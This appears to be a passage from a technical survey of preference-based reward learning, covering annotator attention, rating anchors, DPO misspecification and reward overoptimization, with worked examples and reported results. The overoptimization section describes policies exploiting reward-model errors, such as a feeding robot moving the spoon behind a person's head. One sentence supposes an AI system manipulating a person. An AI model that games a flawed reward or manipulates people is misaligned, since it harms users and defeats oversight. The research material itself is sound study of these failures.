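Here $\Delta$ is the difference in value that the annotator would see after thinking the comparison through, $\beta\ge 0$ is the attention they give it, and $\eta$ is a default, such as a tendency to pick the longer answer. All three can differ from pair to pair. The formula simplifies an economic theory in which people weigh the benefit of looking more closely against the effort it takes, so $\beta$ is low when the relevant information is hard to get.

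If 80% of annotators prefer A, the log-odds are 1.39. All of these explanations fit, up to rounding:

| Value gap, A minus B | Attention | Default towards A |
|---|---|---|
| +5 | 0.28 | 0 |
| 0 | Any | 1.39 |
| −5 | 0.2 | 2.39 |

In the first row, A is far better but annotators barely notice. In the last row, B is far better, but the annotators' habit of picking answers like A outweighs the little they notice. The same calculation works for a whole dataset. Whatever values and levels of attention we assume, we can reproduce every win rate exactly by setting each pair's default to its log-odds minus $\beta\Delta$. We therefore cannot recover the values by collecting more labels of the same kind or training a larger reward model.

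If annotators have no defaults, the better option wins a majority in every comparison to which they pay any attention, so the majorities show which option in each of those pairs is better. The gap between the two options can still be any size, because less attention can always offset a larger gap. If attention is also the same for every pair, the formula reduces to the Bradley-Terry model.

Uneven attention can make a Bradley-Terry fit rank answers wrongly even when the majority prefers the better answer in every pair. In Xing's example, A, B and C have values of 2, 1 and 0. With one choice of parameters, A beats each of the others 60% of the time, while B beats C 88% of the time because the difference between B and C is easy to spot. If the data contain all three pairs equally often, the fit puts B first, since B's average win rate is 64% and A's is 60%. A consistent default, such as giving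 every answer in a familiar format the same bonus, may be undetectable because the learned score includes the bonus and can fit the data perfectly.

Near-even splits are also ambiguous. The two answers may be about equally good, or one may have a serious flaw that few people notice. Even if we know how much attention annotators pay and there is no default, low attention makes labels much less informative. With a value gap of 1, identifying the better answer with at most a 5% chance of error takes at least 4 labels when attention is 1 and at least 325 when it is 0.1.

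Xing looked for signs of uneven attention in 15,001 votes from Chatbot Arena, covering 74 pairs of language models. If a single score per model explained the votes, the log-odds would sum to zero around every closed loop of models. About 4.2% of the squared variation in log-odds did not cancel in this way, compared with an average of 2.5% in data simulated from the best-fitting Bradley-Terry model. Chance would produce such a large share less than 1% of the time. But the misfit was small, and counting ties as half a win weakened the evidence. Pooling votes from different people and prompts could also have caused the misfit.

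A reanalysis of a perception experiment gives more direct evidence that people respond differently to the same gap. In 31,854 trials, 25 people judged which of two bars was closer to a target angle. The same difference in angle changed the log-odds six times as much for the most sensitive person as for the least sensitive one. The experiment cannot show how much of this variation came from attention and how much from eyesight.

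### Annotators who may be answering backwards

A related ambiguity arises when a learner tries to estimate how reliable each annotator is. Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues (2026), in *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip*, model annotator $k$ as preferring clip $i$ to clip $j$ with probability

$$P_k(i\succ j)=\sigma\big(\alpha_k(R_i-R_j)\big).$$

The trust value $\alpha_k$ is positive for a reliable annotator, zero for one who answers at random, and negative for one who consistently picks the worse clip. Suppose three annotators each pick clip A over clip B 80% of the time, and a fourth picks B 80% of the time. A reward gap of 1.39 with trust values of 1, 1, 1 and −1 fits these choices as well as a gap of −1.39 with trust values of −1, −1, −1 and 1. In general, flipping the sign of the reward and of every trust value leaves all the probabilities unchanged, because the two sign changes cancel, as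 they did for the planner and the reward.

Hosseini and colleagues prove that if the comparisons link all the clips, and the annotators overlap on enough pairs, the data determine the reward except for its sign, its scale and an added constant. The sign matters most, because a policy trained on the reversed reward learns to do what people want to avoid.

The method chooses the sign by starting with a reward of zero and equal trust in every annotator, so that the first training step follows the majority. In simulations, it recovered the right sign in all 200 runs with three reliable annotators and one contrary one, and in none of the 200 runs with one reliable annotator and three contrary ones. With a large random starting reward, it succeeded in only 36% of runs with the reliable majority. The likelihood is the same for both signs, so the sign came from the starting point and the assumption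 that the majority is reliable. Knowing that one particular annotator is reliable would also determine the sign.

The model treats an annotator with different values the same as one who misread the instructions. If the fourth annotator sincerely prefers B, the method flips their answers and counts them as further evidence for A.

### Ratings on a common scale

Several researchers propose collecting other data to narrow down what comparisons leave open. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) adds ratings to the version of distributional preference learning that gives each answer a normal distribution of scores, with mean $r$ and standard deviation $s$. As before, comparisons don't determine the zero of these scores. They also don't determine the unit, because multiplying every mean and standard deviation by the same positive number changes no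 win rate.

Fang and colleagues add two thresholds, $\tau_1<\tau_2$, which we can think of as "acceptable" and "good". Let $q_1$ and $q_2$ be the shares of ratings that put an answer above each threshold, and let $z_k=\Phi^{-1}(q_k)$ be the point below which a standard normal variable falls with probability $q_k$. Then

$$s=\frac{\tau_2-\tau_1}{z_1-z_2},\qquad r=\tau_1+s\,z_1.$$

Suppose the thresholds for "acceptable" and "good" are 0 and 1. If 84% of raters find an answer acceptable and 50% find it good, its mean utility is 1 and the standard deviation is about 1. If 60% find another answer acceptable and 50% find it good, its mean utility is also 1, but the standard deviation is about 4, so raters disagree about it much more.

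Ratings can distinguish cases that comparisons cannot. In the earlier example, the comparisons were identical whether the minority valued an answer at 1 or at 10. With rating thresholds of 0.5 and 5, the minority would rate the answer above only the first threshold if they valued it at 1, and above both if they valued it at 10. This requires everyone to mean the same thing by "good", and the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem does not provide that comparison between people. The formulas for $r$ and $s$ also require the values to follow a normal distribution. Ratings don't solve the problem of attention either, since someone who misses a flaw when comparing two answers can also miss it when rating one.

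The method improved reward models on four datasets with split preferences. These datasets lacked suitable ratings, so Fang and colleagues created ratings by applying thresholds to scores from existing reward models or from judges, most of which were language models. The results show that such ratings are useful for training, but they don't show that people share a scale.

### Measuring the strength of a preference

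People can also reveal which of two preferences is stronger. If they prefer A to B more strongly than B to C, then B's utility is closer to C's than to A's. With a rich enough set of options, ranking preferences by strength determines the utility except for its zero point and unit. Debreu's theorem, described earlier, uses win rates to rank these differences in utility.

*ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) ranks comparisons by indirect signs of preference strength, such as how quickly someone answered. Some people answer more slowly than others, so the method ranks comparisons only within a group, for example those made by one annotator. It then fits a utility so that faster choices tend to have larger utility gaps between the two options. The method assumes only that faster answers within a group tend to mean stronger preferences, so it doesn't need a formula that converts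 seconds into utility.

In tests with simulated response times, the method needed 61% to 83% as much data as a Bradley-Terry fit to do equally well. The advantage disappeared when Kaufmann and colleagues shuffled the times, so it came from the timing. In their language-model tests, they used agreement between annotators, rather than response times, as the sign of strength. Agreement is a poor measure of importance, as the earlier example of the spelling mistake showed.

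Real response times from the bar experiment support the idea. People took 2.2 seconds on average when the bars were equally close to the target, and 1.4 seconds when the difference was largest. Xing estimates that the timing of a single choice carried 0.035 bits of information about the size of that difference, which is little but far more than the 0.0001 bits carried by the choice itself.

Xing suggests that response times could help distinguish a near-tie from a large gap that people fail to see. The experiment doesn't establish this, because its larger gaps were also easier to see. Someone who overlooks a subtle error in a chatbot's answer may take just as long as someone choosing between two equally good answers, while a minor but obvious spelling mistake would probably get a quick response. Response times may therefore measure how large the gap seems to the annotator.

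### Longer rankings and repeated questions

Cherapanamjeri, Daskalakis and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Correlated Reward Models*, assume that people's utilities follow a joint normal distribution, in which someone who likes one answer may also tend to like another. They prove that no set of pairwise comparisons can identify these correlations, but that choices of the best of three options identify all the means and correlations once we fix a zero point and a unit.

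For example, suppose people split evenly between each pair of three answers, two of which are paraphrases of each other. If the three utilities were independent, each answer would be best for a third of people. But if people who like one paraphrase nearly always like the other, the third answer is best for about half of people and each paraphrase for about a quarter. The correlation can help a developer predict what a user will like from their earlier choices.

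Raheja and Pochhi report a similar result for annotators of several hidden types, where rankings of at least three answers are necessary to identify the mix of types. Longer rankings still don't measure how strongly an annotator prefers one answer to another, because an error-free ranking contains only the order. Cherapanamjeri and colleagues recover the strength of preferences as well as the order only because they assume a normal distribution.

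Comparing choices from pairs with choices from triples can also reveal habits of choice if we know their general form. *Decision Making under Dual-System Thinking* (2026) models a person whose choices combine two modes of thinking. In this model, we can identify the person's full ranking and the model's other parameters from how relative choice probabilities change when a third option is added. Armstrong and Mindermann's result allows this kind of psychological assumption, but the conclusion depends on the assumption being correct.

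*What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026) considers two simpler additions, which are asking the same question again and letting people abstain. Repeating a question helps separate lasting differences between annotators from variation in each annotator's own answers. If 80% of people always choose A and the rest always choose B, everyone gives the same answer twice, whereas only 68% do if each person chooses A with a probability of 80%, independently each time. Abstentions can reveal people who have no preference and would pick a side only if they had to.

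None of these data directly raise the attention people pay. Xing therefore recommends helping annotators notice what matters, for example by having AI systems debate the answers being compared. Xing also recommends treating near-even splits on safety-relevant questions as possible failures of evaluation. Helping annotators works only if it raises attention on the comparisons that matter. An assistant that points out one answer's flaws more readily than the other's could also create a new default. To tell whether the assistant raised attention or created a new default, a developer would need some pairs with a known value gap, as with the bars.

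### Changing the annotator instead of the model

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues take the opposite approach and try to make people's choices follow the model that the learner assumes. In the delivery game, they tested three interventions, aimed at either partial return or regret:

- They showed people each clip's partial return or regret, without telling them to use it.
- They taught people to calculate one of these quantities and practise choosing by it, with feedback.
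- They changed only the question, asking "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" to favour partial return, or "Which path reflects better decision-making?" to favour regret.

In a follow-up, people were taught in the delivery game and then gave their preferences in the space-travel game. The table shows whether the target model predicted their choices significantly better than a control group's, and whether their labels led to a good policy more often.

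| Intervention | Target | People (target, control) | Choices moved towards the target | Learned reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Showing the quantity | Partial return | 39, 42 | Yes | Better |
| Showing the quantity | Regret | 43, 42 | Yes | Better |
| Teaching | Partial return | 10, 10 | Yes | Worse |
| Teaching | Regret | 10, 10 | Yes | Better |
| Teaching, then a new game | Partial return | 10, 10 | Yes | Better |
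| Teaching, then a new game | Regret | 10, 10 | No | Better |
| Changing the question | Partial return | 9, 9 | Yes, slightly | Better |
| Changing the question | Regret | 9, 9 | Not significantly | Better |

Showing annotators the quantity works, but calculating it requires the true reward, which a developer doesn't have. Teaching annotators to judge by it is more practical and also had clear effects within the same game. The effect of teaching regret did not carry over to the new game, and Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues attribute this to fatigue. People taught regret reported more trouble concentrating than those taught partial return. The control group's choices were also already fairly close to what regret predicts, which left less room for improvement.

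The last column is weaker evidence because it rests on an informal comparison of performance curves. The reward also improved in one case where choices had not moved towards the target, and got worse in one case where they had. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues attribute this to the partial return model's identifiability problems, which remain even if people follow the model perfectly.

Changing the question can have unintended effects. In the version with random tunnels, the question about outcomes moved people's choices significantly towards regret.

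### Does this measure a preference or make one?

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues say that they change how people express a reward function without changing the reward function itself. This is plausible in their experiments because they had taught everyone the rewards beforehand. A participant who learned to choose by partial return still knew that hitting a sheep lost them 50 points. The training is like agreeing on what an answer means, as when a survey asks people to rate a restaurant's food and ignore the price.

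Annotators of chatbot answers have no such list of rewards. Suppose a developer trains them to judge accuracy and ignore tone. The training may change only what they report, so that they would still say tone matters to them, or it may change what they value, so that they care less about tone. The developer cannot tell which happened from the labels alone. Armstrong and Mindermann describe the same ambiguity when an AI system manipulates someone. A new reward with the old planner explains the person's new behaviour as well as the old reward with a new planner does.

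The distinction also assumes that people had a definite preference before anyone asked. Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that even the order of questions affects how people judge their own values. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues cite studies in which annotators changed their responses because they knew that an AI system would learn from their answers, and argue that collecting preferences is a form of survey design. If someone has no settled view on how much tone matters, no wording of the question can be neutral, and the instructions partly determine what the reward model learns.

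A developer could test for this by training one group to judge by partial return and another by regret, then fitting each group's labels with the matching model. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also suggest collecting both kinds of data, but because they provide complementary information, as in the earlier lottery ticket example. If the training changed only how people express their values, a single reward function should explain both sets of answers. If none does, the training may have changed at least one group's values, or at least one of the models may still be wrong.

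## Direct Preference Optimization when the policy cannot express the reward

Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) trains a policy on comparisons without first fitting a reward model. Under the right conditions, one can recover the true reward from the trained policy. One condition is that the policy can represent the distribution over answers that the reward implies, which a real language model may not be able to do.

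### Deriving the loss

Two-stage training fits a reward and then uses reinforcement learning to approach $\pi^*$, the policy that maximises average reward minus the KL penalty. Rafailov and colleagues instead take the first section's exact formula for that policy and solve it for the reward:

$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x).$$

Computing the normalising term $Z(x)$ would require a sum over every possible answer. But the Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so $\beta\log Z(x)$ cancels. Substituting the rest into the cross-entropy loss gives

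$$\text{loss}(\pi)=-\sum_{(x,\,y_w,\,y_l)}\log\sigma\Big(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\Big).$$

A language model can compute all of these probabilities, so ordinary supervised training can minimise the loss. DPO's implicit reward, $\hat r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}$, measures how much more likely training has made an answer.

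Suppose answers A, B and C have true rewards of 1, 2 and 0, the reference policy gives them equal probability, and $\beta=1$. As in the earlier example, the best policy gives B 66.5% of the time. This is about twice B's reference probability, so B's implicit reward is $\ln 2\approx 0.69$. The implicit rewards of A and C are −0.31 and −1.31. All three are 1.31 below the true reward, because $\log Z=1.31$. Rafailov and colleagues prove that such a shift always exists, so DPO can in principle represent any reward up to a constant for each prompt. If we count the KL penalty as part of the return, $\beta\log Z(x)$ is the value of the prompt, and the implicit reward is the reward minus that value. This is why *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) describes the implicit reward as an optimal advantage.

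The implicit reward equals the true reward up to that constant only if annotators follow the Bradley-Terry model, the comparisons link all the answers, training reaches the minimum of the loss, and the policy can express the best distribution. *Direct Preference Optimization with Rating Information* (Viano, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) states the last condition as an assumption about every bounded reward, and notes that even the derivation of the DPO loss needs it.

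A policy can have a correct implicit reward and still favour the worse answer. In the example about the president, 80% of annotators preferred GPT-4's answer. If the reference policy gives that answer 10% of the time and "Jacob Zuma" 90%, DPO with $\beta=1$ changes the odds from 1:9 to 4:9, so the better answer appears only 31% of the time. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, argue from such cases that the two methods are equivalent only when the best policy under the KL penalty already favours the preferred answers. They acknowledge, however, that two-stage training with the correct reward also ends at 31%. They argue that DPO pursues a different objective when this condition fails, but the loss they use counts each pair only in the direction of the preferred answer. If the loss also includes the 20% of votes for "Jacob Zuma", both methods have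 the same optimum.

Wills, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization*, therefore judge DPO by how often it raises the preferred answer's probability relative to the rejected answer's. They warn that a higher relative probability doesn't guarantee better answers, since both can lose probability to a third answer.

### A policy with one parameter

*Why DPO Is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) examines what happens when the policy cannot express the best distribution. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows $10^{50}$ possible ten-token answers, and a language model with 8 billion parameters cannot set all their probabilities independently. Making one answer more likely changes the probabilities of others. The model can therefore express only some implicit rewards, and the true reward may not be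 among them.

Gopalan and colleagues assume that a true reward exists and that annotators follow the Bradley-Terry model exactly. They prove that, with unlimited data, DPO picks the implicit reward that minimises

$$\sum_{x,y,y'} n_{x,y,y'}\;\mathrm{KL}\Big(\sigma\big(r(x,y)-r(x,y')\big)\,\Big\|\,\sigma\big(\hat r(x,y)-\hat r(x,y')\big)\Big),$$

where $n_{x,y,y'}$ is the number of times annotators compared the two answers. This is a projection like the one for preferences that no score can represent, but the cause is different. Wills and colleagues show that a larger network can remove the error from a limited policy, while no network can remove the error from preferences without a score.

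In the example from Gopalan and colleagues, the true rewards are again 1, 2 and 0, but the policy has a single parameter $\theta$. It gives A, B and C probabilities proportional to $e^\theta$, $e^{-\theta}$ and 1, starting from $\theta=0$, where all three are equally likely. Up to a shared constant, its implicit rewards are $(a,-a,0)$ with $a=\beta\theta$. The policy can raise A relative to C only by lowering B by the same factor. No value of $a$ reproduces the true gaps:

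| Pair | True gap | Implicit gap |
|---|---|---|
| A minus B | −1 | $2a$ |
| B minus C | 2 | $-a$ |
| A minus C | 1 | $a$ |

We can find the compromise approximately by replacing the logistic loss with squared errors in the gaps:

$$n_{AB}(2a+1)^2+n_{BC}(a+2)^2+n_{AC}(a-1)^2.$$

Setting the slope to zero gives

$$a=\frac{n_{AC}-2n_{AB}-2n_{BC}}{4n_{AB}+n_{BC}+n_{AC}}.$$

With equal counts, $a=-3/6=-0.5$, which favours B, the best answer. With 5 comparisons of A with B, 5 of B with C and 50 of A with C, $a=30/75=0.4$, which favours A and makes B the least likely answer. Most of the data now correctly show that A is better than C, and to fit them the policy has to make A more likely, which makes B less likely.

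The paper's own experiments used the actual DPO loss with $\beta=1$, so $\theta$ equals $a$:

| Comparisons (AB, BC, AC) | Least-squares $a$ | DPO's $\theta$ | Probabilities of A, B, C | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | 0 | 33%, 33%, 33% | 1.00 |
| 10, 10, 10 | −0.5 | −0.43 | 21%, 48%, 31% | 1.17 |
| 5, 5, 50 | +0.4 | +0.40 | 47%, 21%, 32% | 0.895 |

The approximation is close in both cases. It overshoots with equal counts because the logistic curve flattens for large gaps, so the loss puts less weight on the gap of 2 between B and C. With 5 comparisons for each of the other pairs, the actual loss favours A over B once A and C are compared more than about 18 times, while the approximation gives a threshold of 20.

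In the last row, training made the policy worse, even though every label came from the true reward. Neither more labels in the same proportions nor a better optimiser would help. Annotators compared every pair and the reference policy gives each answer a third of the time, so missing data aren't the cause. With these counts, the DPO variants IPO and DPOP (which penalises making the preferred answer less likely) also put B last, though they lost less reward.

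The choice of which pairs to label usually matters only for labeling cost. *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?* (Han, Goyal and Ma, 2026) reduces the number of labels DPO needs by generating many answers per prompt and selecting the most informative pairs for annotators. The paper assumes that the policy class contains DPO's target policy, so the choice of pairs affects only how quickly DPO finds it. In the example above, the choice of pairs changes which policy DPO finds, even with unlimited labels.

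### Why two-stage training avoids the reversal

A separate reward model can give A, B and C any scores. With enough data, it learns 1, 2 and 0 up to a constant, regardless of how often annotators compared each pair. The policy's limits matter only in the second stage, which searches for the best available policy under the correct reward.

Near the starting policy, we can work out this second stage by hand. At $\theta=0$, a small increase in $\theta$ raises A's probability and lowers B's, each at a rate of one third, so average reward changes at a rate of $(1-2)/3=-1/3$. The KL divergence is approximately $\theta^2/3$. Training therefore maximises roughly

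$$1-\frac{\theta}{3}-\frac{\beta\theta^2}{3},$$

which is highest at $\theta=-\frac{1}{2\beta}$. This favours B, and the comparison counts do not appear anywhere. For policies with many parameters, Gopalan and colleagues derive the corresponding formula, which is a natural gradient step: it moves in the direction that raises average reward most for a given change in the policy's probabilities.

These formulas are accurate only when $\beta$ is large enough to keep the policy close to its starting point. With $\beta=1$ the formula gives $\theta=-0.5$, but the exact optimum is about −1.0, with an average reward of 1.42. For any $\beta$, two-stage training cannot reduce average reward if the reward model is correct and the second stage finds the best policy. This is because the starting policy has zero penalty, so a policy with a better score after the penalty must have at least as high an average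 reward. DPO has no such guarantee because its loss measures how well the policy predicts comparisons, not its average reward.

With $\beta=1$, the formula for two-stage training and the least-squares fit to equal counts both give −0.5. They always agree if both answers in each pair are independent draws from the reference policy, because the least-squares fit then gives each answer the same weight as the average reward does. The logistic loss follows the least-squares fit closely only when reward gaps are small. The reversal happened because annotators compared A with C far more often than they would have with independent draws. A similar mismatch between the comparisons and the reference policy caused the worst losses of average utility in "Many annotators, one score".

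### Adding offsets to the loss

Gopalan and colleagues propose AuxDPO, which aims for the two-stage solution without a reward model. It adds an adjustable offset $\delta$ to each answer's implicit reward, so the loss uses

$$\hat r(x,y_w)-\hat r(x,y_l)+\delta(x,y_w)-\delta(x,y_l).$$

Unrestricted offsets could fit all the labels by themselves, and the policy would learn nothing. AuxDPO therefore allows only offsets that would not move the policy if we added them to the reward in two-stage training, at least near the starting point. In the example, that training depends only on A's reward minus B's. The offsets for A and B must therefore be equal, while C's can be anything. The true rewards then split exactly:

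$$(1,2,0)=(-0.5,\,0.5,\,0)+(1.5,\,1.5,\,0).$$

AuxDPO fits the comparisons with an implicit reward that the policy can express plus an allowed offset. This fits every pair perfectly, so the comparison counts no longer matter. In the paper's experiments, AuxDPO found $\theta=-0.50$ with both sets of counts, for an average reward of 1.20. This matches the approximate two-stage solution but falls short of the exact solution of $\theta=-1.0$, because the offsets come from the same approximation.

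The tests on language models compared AuxDPO with DPO, IPO and DPOP. One experiment trained Llama 3.1 8B either on UltraFeedback or on questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, with the correct answer as the preferred one. The table shows the percentage of MMLU-Pro questions each trained model answered correctly. The model scored 25.4% before this training.

| Training data | DPO | IPO | DPOP | AuxDPO |
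|---|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | 27.1 | 31.7 | 32.6 | 39.3 |
| MMLU-Pro | 46.6 | 47.2 | 48.3 | 52.0 |

After training on UltraFeedback, DPO did worse than the original model in five of the ten subjects reported, including law and history, while AuxDPO improved in all ten. AuxDPO also gave the preferred answer a higher probability than the rejected one more often than DPO did, in all 12 combinations of three models, two benchmarks and two kinds of training data. For the 8-billion-parameter model, AuxDPO used nearly three times as much GPU memory as DPO.

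These gains are large, but it is not clear that they come from the mechanism in the example. The theory matters most when a policy has fewer parameters than there are answers to score. An 8-billion-parameter model has far more parameters than a preference dataset has answers. It may therefore be able to match any reward on the training answers, in which case only an offset of zero satisfies the constraint exactly. For large models, Gopalan and colleagues enforce the constraint only approximately, one batch at a time, and deliberately keep the offsets away from zero. Some evidence supports their explanation, because AuxDPO also did significantly better than DPO when they trained only the last layer or a small adapter, which limits what the policy can express. AuxDPO is meant to reproduce the result of two-stage training, but they did not compare the two methods on language models.

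### When each method wins

A reward model can also be too limited to express the true reward. In *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, Shi, Zhou and colleagues (2025) compare the methods in all four cases, with the policy and the reward model each either expressive enough or too limited. They assume unlimited data, annotators who follow the Bradley-Terry model, and training that always finds the optimum. They score a policy by its average true reward minus the KL penalty.

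| Can the reward model express the true reward? | Can the policy express the best distribution? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Both methods find the best policy |
| Yes | No | Two-stage training finds the best available policy; DPO may not |
| No | Yes | DPO finds the best policy; two-stage training may not |
| No | No | Equal if both can express the same rewards; otherwise either can win |

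Their example for the second row uses the same one-parameter policy as Gopalan and colleagues, but with true rewards of 1, 1 and 0. DPO has to fit $(a,-a,0)$ to these rewards. Since A and B are equally good, the best fit is $a=0$, which leaves the policy unchanged and still giving C a third of the time. With $\beta=0.1$, two-stage training gives A almost always, which raises the score from 0.67 to 0.89. It could equally well choose B. The comparison counts are balanced here, so the cause is different from before. DPO fails because the best policy is far from the starting policy, where the local approximation no longer holds. With $\beta=1$, the penalty is strong enough that the starting policy is best, and the two methods agree.

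For the third row, Shi and colleagues move the restriction to the reward model, which must score C exactly halfway between A and B. The best fit gives all three answers the same score, so the second stage has nothing to improve. DPO with an unrestricted policy learns the correct gaps between the answers' scores and gives A half the time and B the other half.

When both the reward model and the policy are limited, a worse reward model can lead to a better policy. In one example, the reward model can only rank A slightly above C and C slightly above B, even though A and B are equally good. Training on it still reduces C's share from 33% to 24%, for a score of 0.73, while DPO's score stays at 0.67.

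Shi and colleagues also consider online DPO, which collects new comparisons between the policy's own answers during training. In an example where the reward model and the policy can express the same set of rewards, but that set excludes the true one, online DPO beats both other methods. In an example where only the policy is limited, it reaches the same poor solution as ordinary DPO.

It is hard to know which row describes a real chatbot, because the smaller model is not necessarily the weaker one. OpenAI's InstructGPT used a reward model with 6 billion parameters and a policy with 175 billion, but a small network may be enough if the reward is simpler than the best policy. Shi and colleagues argue that it usually is. A reward model sees the whole answer before scoring it, while a policy writes one token at a time and must account for everything that might follow to choose the first token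 well.

This difference also affects how much data each method needs, even if neither is misspecified. Shi and colleagues construct a task with two-token answers, where the first token's reward depends on only $k$ of $d$ features. The right probability for that token also depends on what the reference policy would write next, which can involve all $d$ features. With $n$ labels, a reward learner that looks for a few relevant features can reduce its error to about $k\log d/n$, while DPO's error is at least about $d/n$. With $k=10$ and $d=10{,}000$, and ignoring constants, the reward learner needs about a hundredth as many labels. This reward learner takes a lot of computation. A version that takes less has a guaranteed error that shrinks only as $1/\sqrt{n}$, so its proven advantage over DPO disappears once there are enough labels.

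The experiments used GPT-2 Large, a small model by current standards, with another language model as the true reward. Two-stage training did better than online DPO when only the policy was limited, by freezing half its layers, and online DPO did better when only the reward model was limited, as the theory predicts. In a separate test with 1,000 to 9,000 comparisons, a reward model predicted preferences better than DPO's implicit reward when data were scarce.

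The theory also assumes that reinforcement learning finds the best policy, which it often fails to do. In the original DPO experiments, Rafailov and colleagues trained GPT-2 Large to write positive film reviews, with a sentiment classifier as the true reward. DPO achieved a higher reward than PPO, the usual reinforcement learning algorithm for language models, at every level of KL divergence, even when PPO had access to the true reward. Misspecification cannot explain this, because PPO with the true reward and exact training would have done at least as well as DPO. In later work that Shi and colleagues cite, PPO with large batches and other adjustments consistently outperformed DPO on benchmarks. The review *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) also reports cases where DPO had a lower win rate than two-stage training.

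## Policies that optimise a learned reward beyond the compared cases

A learned reward can predict people's choices almost perfectly and still train a bad policy. Comparisons test the reward only on behaviour that annotators saw, while training pushes the policy towards whatever behaviour scores highest. That may be good behaviour that nobody had compared, or behaviour that scores highly only because the learned reward is wrong about it. Training can produce a bad policy in this way even when the environment stays the same, ending an episode early or late brings no advantage, and the policy can express any distribution over answers.

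### One bad answer in a thousand

Suppose the reference policy gives each of 1,000 answers equally often. Of these, 999 have a true reward of 1, and the reward model scores them correctly. The other answer has a true reward of 0, but the reward model scores it 10. The average error is 10/1,000, or 0.01.

The mistake is hard to detect with held-out comparisons. If both answers in each pair come from the reference policy, only about one pair in 500 includes the bad answer. Annotators with standard logistic noise reject it 73% of the time, while the score predicts that they almost always choose it. This wrong prediction raises the average loss only from 0.693 to 0.705. A set of 300 comparisons has a 55% chance of not including the bad answer.

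An unrestricted policy trained on this score always gives the bad answer. With a KL penalty, the exact solution gives it with probability

$$\frac{e^{10/\beta}}{e^{10/\beta}+999\,e^{1/\beta}}.$$

| Policy | Probability of the bad answer | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 0.1% | 0.999 |
| KL penalty, $\beta=2$ | 8% | 0.92 |
| KL penalty, $\beta=1$ | 89% | 0.11 |
| Highest-scoring of 100 samples | 10% | 0.90 |
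| Highest-scoring of 1,000 samples | 63% | 0.37 |
| No restriction | 100% | 0 |

Setting $\beta=2$ looks fairly safe only because the wrong score is 10. If it were 20, the average error would still be only 0.02, but the policy would give the bad answer 93% of the time. A developer who doesn't know about the bad answer cannot tell how large $\beta$ needs to be.

### High accuracy, low success

Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, found the same pattern with simulated robots. Their three main tasks were moving the tip of a robot arm to a target, feeding a person with a spoon, and scratching an itch on a person's arm. Each task had a known true reward. To get behaviour of varying quality, they replaced some or all of the actions of a policy trained on the true reward with random ones. A program then compared pairs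 of the resulting trajectories and always labelled the one with the higher true reward as preferred. They trained a neural network on 52,326 of these comparisons to predict reward, then trained a new policy on the learned reward.

| Task | Learned reward's accuracy on new pairs | True return when trained on learned / true reward | Success when trained on learned / true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching | 96.6% | −42.7 / −5.6 | 10% / 83% |
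| Feeding | 97.6% | −27.4 / 128.9 | 60% / 99% |
| Scratching | 92.8% | −47.2 / 248.4 | 1% / 97% |

In all three tasks, the learned reward scored the bad policy higher than the good one (277 to 124 in feeding, for example), so weak policy training cannot explain these failures. The accuracy figures are also less impressive than they look, because many pairs were easy to rank, with a competent trajectory compared to a nearly random one.

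In the feeding task, most trajectories approached the mouth from the front. The network learned to reward a lower signed difference between the positions of the spoon and the mouth, when it should have rewarded a smaller distance. The two are equivalent only while the spoon is in front of the mouth, so the trained robot moved the spoon past the mouth and behind the person's head.

Tien and colleagues then varied the network's inputs. In the reaching task, the true reward depends only on the distance to the target and the effort the arm uses, but the network also received distractor features such as joint angles and speeds. In the training data, faster arms happened to have slightly higher rewards, so the robot learned to fold its arm and spin. Removing the distractors greatly improved the policy. It did not help in the feeding task, where the true reward does depend on the misleading feature.

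In another test, the reward network could not see what happened to the food. The robot brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled its contents, and it succeeded only 4% of the time, compared with 97% when the network could see all the relevant features. A policy that lacked the same information but trained on the true reward succeeded 99% of the time, so the robot failed because the network could not learn the reward without seeing the food.

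A more accurate learned reward did not reliably produce a better policy. In the reaching task, increasing the number of comparisons from 780 to 52,326 raised accuracy from 93.9% to 96.6%, but the trained policy's true return fell from −13.3 to −42.7. In the feeding task, more data raised both accuracy and return, though the return stayed far below that of a policy trained on the true reward. More data did fix the learned reward in a simpler task, controlling a simulated runner whose true reward depends mostly on its forward speed. There, the reward learned from the largest dataset correctly preferred the good policy.

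### What a small average error guarantees

How much a policy can lose depends on how much more often it gives certain answers than the reference policy does. For a given prompt, Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, measure this by

$$C(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}\right].$$

This quantity is 1 for the reference policy. If the reference policy is equally likely to give any of 1,000 answers, the quantity is 1,000 for a policy that always gives the same one of them. A low value means the reference policy covers the new policy's answers well. Let $\varepsilon^2$ be the reward model's mean squared error on the reference policy's answers.

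Huang and colleagues prove a limit on every algorithm that has only the score and the reference policy to work with. Take any such algorithm, any prompt, any reference policy, and any coverage level $C^*$ from 16 up to the highest that a policy can have. Then there are a true reward, a reward model with error at most $\varepsilon^2$, and a policy with $C(\pi)\le C^*$ whose average true reward beats the algorithm's by at least

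$$\tfrac14\,\varepsilon\sqrt{C^*}.$$

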